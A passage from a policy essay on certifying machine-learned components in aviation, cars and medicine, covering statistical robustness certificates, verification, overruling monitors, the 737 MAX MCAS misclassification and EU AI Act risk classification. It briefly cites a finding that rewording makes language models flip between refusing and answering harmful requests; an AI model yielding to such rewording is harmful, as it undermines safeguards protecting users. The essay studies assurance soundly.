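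Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. An AI developer who fixes each failure by retraining has a worse problem, because retraining can also introduce new errors.

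### Why conventional software gets through

These limits apply to all software, but regulators approve conventional programs at level A because engineers can support a claim that a program is correct by reading it, tracing its requirements and checking its logic. Rushby's formula multiplies the chance that software has any dangerous fault by the chance of failure if it has one. Careful development can make the first factor small, so testing only has to show that the second is moderately small.

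A detector known to miss one person in 100 is certainly imperfect, so no part of the claim can rest on the chance that it is perfect, and testing has to support all of it. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, but expects authorities to require them for learned components. This difference is reasonable when developers measure success by an error rate and have no proof of correctness to offer instead.

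### Certification against a declared threshold

In April 2026, Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed a statistical certificate for neural networks. It would work like this for a car's detector:

1. The authority publishes a maximum failure probability and the disturbances that the detector must tolerate, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise.
2. The developer takes images that the detector classifies correctly, makes many disturbed copies of each, and records the detector's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
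3. If these scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the developer uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win. The developer may first transform the scores to make them fit.
4. The developer averages the results over many images, adds a margin for sampling error, and gets the certificate if the total is within the limit.

This has the advantage that the authority must say openly how much risk it accepts, and an assessor can repeat the test after every update without seeing inside the model. On networks of 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact results and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

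Top-level failure rates are far harder to certify. For their braking example, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required number of samples in advance, but they don't calculate it. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images. A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million images per second. The inequality requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare, but even a test with no failures would need 4.6 billion independent images. The hourly limit must also be converted into a limit per image, which is much lower for a camera that takes several images a second.

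A curve fitted to the scores can be extended to events that nobody has observed, but a small misfit matters most at the curve's far end. In one test with typing errors in text, the method estimated that a language model was robust 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate is very close, but its error is still 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 10⁻⁹. The scores in such tests often didn't fit the normal curve, in which case Levy and Perl say the formal guarantee no longer holds.

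The method also starts from images that the detector gets right. The calculation leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses in the original photograph, so the certificate covers robustness to disturbances but not the overall miss rate. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, unfairness and unfamiliar conditions. Their braking case is an illustration, with no measured result from a real car. The certificate would be most useful at lower levels, where limits of a few per cent are acceptable, as long as the developer also reports the ordinary miss rate.

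### From a safety target to a test set

Pai's method starts from the hazard and calculates how well the model has to perform. In the example, a camera system warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are already looking for signs, so a missed warning counts as minor, and the safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000.

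The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses 10% of images, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 is about one in 20,000, well within the target. The highest acceptable miss rate is about 12.4%. Pai calculates that the developer needs at least 26,393 independent images to confirm with enough precision that the network stays below that rate. A company could collect a test set of that size, although it is large for a minor failure.

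The same arithmetic makes the top level look easy to reach, but only because it assumes that the network's errors on different images are independent. Under that assumption, a network that missed 2% of images would miss seven or more of 12 less than once in a billion approaches. If snow covers the sign on one approach in 1,000, however, the network may miss it in all 12 images. The system would then fail at least once in 1,000 approaches, five times as often as even the minor target allows.

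Bounds on generalisation face the same obstacle. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA acknowledges bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. EASA's proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into a bound that the developer derives in advance and a check of the finished model. This would help developers who can check a model thoroughly but can't derive a useful bound from theory.

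### Proofs about networks and complete checks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including ones that no tester would try. The tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system. Levy and Perl report that such methods become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. A later comparison of several similar tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

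A network's size may be an easier problem than specifying what the network must do. An engineer can write down what a collision-avoidance network must never advise when another aircraft is close, because distance and heading are among its inputs. The person detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can define a person in pixels. A proof could show that slightly darkening one photograph doesn't change the detector's answer, but not that the detector finds people.

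The Safety Net described in the aviation section avoids this difficulty by checking a network against a complete table of correct answers and storing a correction for every error. Christensen and colleagues used 40 small networks for horizontal avoidance, each with 53,792 possible inputs, and nine for vertical avoidance, each with about four million. They deliberately trained and tested on the same data. This would normally make a test worthless, but it is legitimate here because the networks only have to reproduce a finite table, not generalise.

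Among three types of network tested at various sizes, three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. The choice affects only how much memory the system needs. On a desktop computer, each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while the real system updates once a second.

The guarantee has three conditions:

- The table must be right, since the network will reproduce its mistakes too.
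- The input must be one of the listed points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, and the 41 bearings in the horizontal table are about nine degrees apart. An older design proved agreement across whole regions between points, but only for a much narrower set of encounters.
- The table must cover real operations. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. At similar spacing, a full version would need about 1.2 billion points for each network.

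A full-size version that met these conditions would deserve consideration for level A, because capping the assurance level of all learned components makes little sense if engineers have checked every output of the network.

### A monitor that can overrule the model

Engineers could also accept an imperfect learned component and add a simple conventional monitor that takes over when the component makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose a car's detector misses one person in 1,000, and a laser scanner that stops the car for any large obstacle misses one in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both miss one person in 10 million.

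Heavy spray, or a person lying flat on the road, could cause both the detector and the scanner to fail. The important figure is therefore the scanner's miss rate among people the detector has missed.

| Scanner's miss rate among people the detector misses | People missed by both |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, if failures are independent | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

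To confirm the top row with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 cases in which the detector missed someone and the scanner did not. The detector misses one person in 1,000, so this would take 30 million encounters. Testing the combined system directly would take the same number, so although the scanner makes the car safer, it doesn't reduce the testing needed to show by how much.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how a shorter test can mislead. Two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but they actually do so once in 10 million. Testing them for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than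 independence would predict.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, avoid having to estimate this dependence. Building on work by Littlewood and Rushby, they pair a highly reliable channel with a second one simple enough for engineers to argue that it has no faults. The chance that both fail is then at most the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second is imperfect. Suppose a drone's learned route planner heads out of its permitted area once in 10,000 hours, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the boundary monitor at one in 1,000. The drone should then leave the area at most once in 10 million hours, leaving aside hardware failures.

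The one-in-1,000 figure is partly a judgement, and it is credible only for a monitor with a clear rule to check, such as a boundary monitor that compares a position with a map. The car's scanner has to perceive people, so it can't be perfect in this sense, however well its software is written.

A monitor also needs a safe action to take. The drone can land, but a car that brakes whenever its two sensors disagree will sometimes brake when no one is there. The automotive ratings gave that error a higher rating than missing a pedestrian.

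Some monitors check the operating conditions instead of the learned component's output, and switch the component off outside its operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts often can't describe this domain completely, particularly how conditions such as weather interact. A second network could learn to recognise unfamiliar conditions, but it would need training, assurance and an operating domain of its own. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate the domain from recorded conditions with a fixed, deterministic formula. This makes the monitor easier to assess, though the model may still perform badly in familiar conditions.

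The US authorities are studying these methods but haven't endorsed one for the top levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA on work from 2021 to 2024, evaluates verification methods, monitors and plans for handling failures in flight. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and concludes that significant advances in assurance are still needed. In another FAA report from 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues base assurance on a few overarching properties of the whole system, an approach that could suit designs that combine a network with a monitor.

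### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding code

The argument for a simple monitor depends on showing that its software has no faults, and AI has recently made this much easier. Formal verification used to take years of expert work, so few projects could do it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

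According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs call the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash or memory error, though they could still return the wrong answer.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects it if the AI has made something up. The hard part is then writing the correct specification. "Never crash" can apply to almost any program, but the drone's developer would need something like "cut the motors within one second of crossing the boundary". If one second is too long, the drone will still come down in the wrong place even though the proof is valid.

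A developer could also try to prove that the network installed on an aircraft agrees with the trained model within a stated rounding error, since the trained model is a precise specification for the installed version. This would strengthen the evidence that EASA requires on conversion, but the installed version would still reproduce the trained model's mistakes.

### Consistency in general-purpose models

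General-purpose models are much further from the upper levels than small single-task networks are. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%.

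The exam drew its questions from those that some model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates may be lower. Even so, a hospital or airline needs the consistent score, because its staff will ask the same thing in many ways. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in wording or format make leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

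Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer would correct occasional errors, but it wouldn't help with questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, which weakens the case for replacing the person detector with a general-purpose model.

### Results that would open the upper levels

Regulators should replace a single ceiling for all learned components with separate conditions for different kinds of function.

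| Function | Evidence that would justify a top level | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| One with a complete table of right answers, such as collision avoidance | A check of every entry in a full-size system, and a proof that covers inputs between entries | Engineers have checked every entry in reduced versions |
| One whose dangerous outputs a simple monitor can always block | A monitor that meets the top level by itself, with proofs of its code and a safe action in every situation | Technically possible for some functions, but EASA gives the network no credit for the monitor |
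| Perception without such a monitor, such as detecting people | Enough failure-free hours on an unchanged version, in all the conditions of use | Practical before sale to about 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| A task for a general-purpose model | The required error rate on that task, across repeated tries and rewordings | Far from the upper levels |

The second row needs a change in the rules as well as better evidence. EASA could assign the top level to the monitor and level C to the network if the manufacturer shows that the monitor catches every dangerous output from the network. EASA is right to refuse to do this when the monitor is another detector, because nobody can show in advance how often the two would fail together.

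For perception, a carmaker could first run a new detector in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with what the drivers did. If a million cars each drove 300 hours a year and met a wide enough range of conditions, one year without a failure could support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take ten years without an update, and few developers would leave a detector unchanged for that long.

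## Whether systems land in the right level, and who checks

Strict requirements at the top level don't protect people from a dangerous system that was initially assigned to a low level. Every tiered scheme relies on people to classify a system correctly, notice when its class no longer fits, and check the evidence competently. Boeing and the FAA failed at all three with the 737 MAX, even though aviation had been grading software for more than 30 years.

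### How MCAS kept its class

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

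Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct the problem. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had none of the stall warnings and conflicting speed readings that the accident crews faced.

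MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees (SCSC, 2021), but the system's hazard class stayed the same.

Accounts differ on how much Boeing reassessed the hazards after the change. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated them again in a simulator and kept the rating. SCSC reports that Boeing ran no further simulator tests of the hazards because it thought them less serious at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software later than the version with only high-speed values. The FAA certified the aircraft with software two revisions newer than that version.

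The low classification also meant that Boeing did not have to do the analysis most likely to show that the classification was wrong. Normally, manufacturers must trace in detail how a failure could arise only if they have rated it hazardous or catastrophic. This analysis would probably have drawn attention to the single sensor. Faulty sensor readings were also foreseeable, since 737s had had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in the previous 17 years.

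Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous in a less common part of the aircraft's flight range, which limited its probability to one in 10 million. It then counted the one in 1,000 chance of the aircraft being in that part of the range toward the limit, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 was enough for the system itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this wasn't a standard way to show compliance.

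Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They landed safely with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

Boeing didn't treat MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. Companies that buy an AI model with a good record in another product could easily make the same mistake.

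### Delegated certification

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. It initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

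The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator is engaged enough. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, and there were signs of undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

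Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher in their preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). They wrote that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and more pilot training, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America. The committee's final report also found that an employee authorised to act for the FAA had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but hadn't passed them on to the agency, according to Business Jet Traveler. In December 2019, before either report came out, the FAA's head had told a House hearing that the certification system wasn't broken but could improve, Good Morning America reported. Boeing's motive is harder to establish than the technical errors, and only one party's staff wrote the reports, but even a company with no bad intentions may prefer the class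 that costs it less.

### Changes that nobody classifies

Boeing had to change its software to give MCAS more authority, but an AI system can gain authority without any change to its code. Suppose a ward installs the fall monitor while nurses still look into every room once an hour. The monitor works well, so after six months the ward stops the hourly rounds at night. If the monitor then misses a fall, the patient may lie on the floor until morning, when previously a nurse would have found them within an hour. The monitor's developer may never learn that the rounds have stopped.

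General-purpose models can also gain new abilities after a customer has classified a product. If a model that drafts discharge letters gets access to the hospital's prescription system, one wrong sentence can become a wrong prescription. The product may still keep its name and original risk file.

### Measurements of classification

In a 2023 study, the German AI initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in companies against drafts of the EU's AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but couldn't classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. These results are now mainly of historical interest because, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the drafts lacked the final law's exemption for listed systems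 that pose little risk.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, assessed 628 German start-ups under the final Act. It classified each use case by a vote among five language models, and two people reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 start-ups. It classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as having at least one high-risk use.

The institute contrasts this with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate doesn't hold for German start-ups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies, classifying each by its riskiest use case. The start-ups had 2,451 use cases in total. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all the use cases would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range.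 Applying the exemption, which the institute didn't do, would lower the share further.

The language models' vote matched the final human decision for 89.6% of the start-ups. Most of the errors were cautious, with the models rating 49 low-risk companies as high-risk. The 89.6% figure probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before deciding, and people are more likely to accept a plausible answer if they see it first.

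Some cases depended on details that a company's website doesn't give. Shift-planning software, for example, might be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics, so a developer could change its risk class by adding a column to a database.

Developers also struggle with the rules. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. In the first group of 11, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using it alone. In the second group, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law applied and required an outside assessment. Answering it properly could require knowledge of 20 laws. The term "safety component" was also difficult,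 partly because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define it differently.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty but didn't report how many answers were right. This omission matters because someone who knows the machinery definition well could misclassify a system without feeling any doubt.

Experts don't always agree either. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two systems. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. For an open-source segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two experts commented that the documentation didn't support the rule the high-risk rating depended on. Better documentation might have settled the disagreement. Two systems are far too few to show how often experts disagree.

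*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a larger test of agreement, in which four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements, rather than AI systems, into three categories. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but it was as low as 0.46 for some pairs and categories. The study notes that raters with similar backgrounds can be consistent without being right. None of these studies tests whether trained assessors would give the same system the same safety integrity level, which a regulator would need to know before relying on another regulator's classification.

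### Reasons to aim low

Under the AI Act, companies that provide or use AI mostly classify their own systems, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes. This makes sense because they know the systems best, but they also pay for whatever compliance the classification requires.

For a small company, the savings from a low risk class could exceed the largest possible fine. Research for the Commission in 2021, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. With a turnover of €5 million, the 3% limit on fines for small companies would be €150,000. The authorities could also order the product off the market, and customers might sue, so breaking the law could still cost more. But a company that expects nobody to check may not worry about these costs.

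A developer can lower a system's risk class without stating anything false, either by declaring a narrow intended use or by splitting the system into parts. The maker of a rescue drone might declare that it is for use only in open countryside, while its sales staff demonstrate it to city fire brigades. A hiring tool might have one module that extracts each applicant's years of experience, another that groups applications by vacancy, and a third that lets recruiters sort a list by any column. Each module looks like it performs a narrow procedural task, but together they rank the applicants, and those ranked low may be overlooked because few recruiters will read the whole list.

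Classification rules should therefore apply to everything the customer receives and to every use that the developer advertises or knows to be common. The panel on the 737 MAX similarly recommended that aircraft manufacturers assess a complete function, including its interfaces and unchanged parts.

Some companies instead have an incentive to seek too high a level, like the security vendors who sought high Common Criteria levels for a small part of a product. A level that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but it takes assessors' time that riskier products need.

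### Who does the checking

| Who checks | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Most listed high-risk uses under the AI Act | Knows the system and can test it early | Saves money if it finds no problems |
| Employees acting for the regulator | Boeing's delegated staff | Expertise and full access | Their employer can put pressure on them |
| An outside body that the developer pays | Notified bodies in the EU | Sees many companies' products | May lose a customer if it is strict |
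| The regulator | The FDA's reviews of medical devices | The developer can't switch to a more lenient one | Often has too few specialists |

Banking combines several of these. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to have models challenged by competent people who hadn't built them. The depth of this work could vary with the model's importance, and many banks turned this into numbered tiers. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority made tiers an explicit expectation in its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. These banks assign each model a tier based on its complexity and its materiality, which is roughly how much the bank depends on it. Supervisors can then examine both the tiers and the models.

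This arrangement has two advantages over self-assessment under the AI Act. The bank loses money if a model prices its loans badly, so it has its own reason to find mistakes. It also deals with the same supervisor year after year, who can ask to see the bank's other models after finding one that is badly classified.

The banks' approach is weaker where people outside the bank bear the harm. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects most applicants who have recently moved to the country. If they are 1% of applicants, the bank loses little business and might put the model in a low tier, even though the rejected applicants may lose the chance to buy a home. An AI regulator that copied this approach would need to add harm to outsiders as a separate reason for a high tier.

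### Too few assessors

Outside checks also depend on having enough people to do them. Makers of medical devices in the EU have often waited more than a year for a notified body's certificate. From August 2028, the same bodies will also have to check many of these devices against AI requirements, and they will need staff who understand both medicine and machine learning.

Britain hopes that a private market will supply the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to using AI. These figures are a poor measure of independent checking because specialist third-party firms make up only a small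 part of the market.

The roadmap identifies gaps in skills, information and quality. An assessor of the hospital fall monitor would need to understand statistics, image recognition and nursing, a combination few people have. The assessor would also need the detector's training records, which the monitor's maker may not be able to get from its supplier. A hospital that receives two assessment reports cannot easily tell which assessor did the better job.

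More training would help with the first gap, but the other two need rules about access and assessors. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so the plans now depend on its successor.

### A prototype for outside assessment

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process that could make assessments more consistent. They wanted it to examine both how a system was built and how well it works, from the first proposal to monitoring in service. They also wanted it to give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and have evidence that it is usable and effective. They cite earlier research by one of them, which found that about two-thirds of existing responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence of this kind.

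The prototype has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, including managers, developers, users and the people affected.
- An interview guide gives the assessor questions for each of these groups.
- A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage and defines how far a team has achieved it.
- A report template, based on business accounting, presents the findings and recommendations.

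An assessor who interviews nurses about the fall monitor might learn that the hourly rounds have ended, which testing the software alone would not reveal.

The team tried the process on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed experienced practitioners. They report early evidence that the process is sound, usable in both organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that the process needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

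These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers applied their own method to only two cases. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. An obvious next step is to have two separate teams assess the same system, since a maturity matrix is only useful for comparisons if different assessors fill it in the same way. Regulators would also need a stricter definition of independence. The paper defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

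### Triggers for a new classification

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers tell the FAA about any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard class. This is a good rule for AI too, because it doesn't rely on the old classification to decide whether a change matters. For the fall monitor, the triggers might be:

| Change | Example | Who would notice first |
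|---|---|---|
| The system can do more without a person | The monitor starts to cancel calls that it considers false alarms | The developer |
| People stop doing a check that limited the harm | The ward ends its hourly rounds | The hospital |
| The users or conditions change | A children's ward installs the monitor | The hospital |
| The model changes | The supplier retrains the detector for a carmaker | The supplier |
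| Experience contradicts an assumption | Nurses take five minutes to arrive instead of two | The hospital |

A trigger should start a short review, which may well confirm the old class. The reviewer should compare the system with the last classified version, not just the previous version, because ten small changes can add up to a large one. Hospitals and suppliers should also have to report such changes, since the developer may not see them.

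Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix for the most advanced AI companies. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for the fast-changing parts of a system. Continuous monitoring would be excessive for a shop's security camera, but answering an annual question about new uses would cost its maker almost nothing.

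### Random audits, incident reports and assigned assessors

Triggers don't help if the first classification was wrong. Regulators could find such errors by auditing a random sample of claims that a system belongs in a low level. Suppose developers file 10,000 of these claims a year, and the regulator audits 300 and finds nine systems that should have been placed higher. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%, so probably between 160 and 560 of the claims are wrong. At 20 hours each, the audits would take about four full-time staff. The regulator could also examine suspicious claims, but it should count them separately, because including them would inflate the estimated error rate.

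A random audit of 3% of claims is a weak deterrent by itself. If a false claim saves a company €200,000, the fine would have to be about €6.7 million for the expected fine to equal the saving. Regulators could make the audits more effective by re-examining all of a company's other products after finding one deliberate misclassification.

Incident reports can reveal errors that an auditor wouldn't think of, but only if people report what they did to prevent harm. On the flight before the first 737 MAX crash, the crew regained control by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but didn't mention cutting the power, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. The next crew therefore didn't know how the previous crew had dealt with the same fault. An AI incident form should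 include a question about whether a person had to step in, even if nobody was hurt. Such reports would also warn regulators earlier than recalls, which come after a manufacturer has accepted that its product has a fault.

Regulators can address the conflict of interest most directly by choosing the assessor themselves. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned environmental auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the assignment alone achieved. Measuring a plant's emissions is also easier than assessing an AI system. Even so, the experiment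 is much better evidence than anyone has for the usual arrangement in AI, where the developer chooses and pays the assessor.

Assigned assessors could be slow to arrive or know too little about the product. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting the developer reject one assessor for lack of expertise, but not a second. Brundage and colleagues suggest less drastic safeguards, such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a supervisory body, similar to the one for auditors of US public companies, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would be enough for most systems. At the top level, where a mistake can kill someone, the regulator should assign the assessor.

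### Finding out where classification goes wrong

A regulator could test these remedies with 200 real systems. Developers would classify their own systems, and two independent teams would then classify each one without seeing the developer's answer. The teams would work first from the documents developers normally file, then with full access to the system and its users.

The pattern of errors would show what to fix. If developers chose levels that were too high about as often as too low, clearer definitions and examples would probably help most. If they mostly chose levels that were too low, the regulator should spend its money on audits and penalties. If the two teams agreed only after they got full access, developers should have to file better documents. If the teams still disagreed after getting full access, the classification rule would be too vague to use.

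The regulator could use the same systems to compare assessors. It would choose the assessor for half of the systems, let the developers choose for the rest, and plant a few known faults in every system, such as test images that also appear in the training data. If the assessors chosen by the regulator found many more of the planted faults, it would be hard to justify letting developers choose their own.
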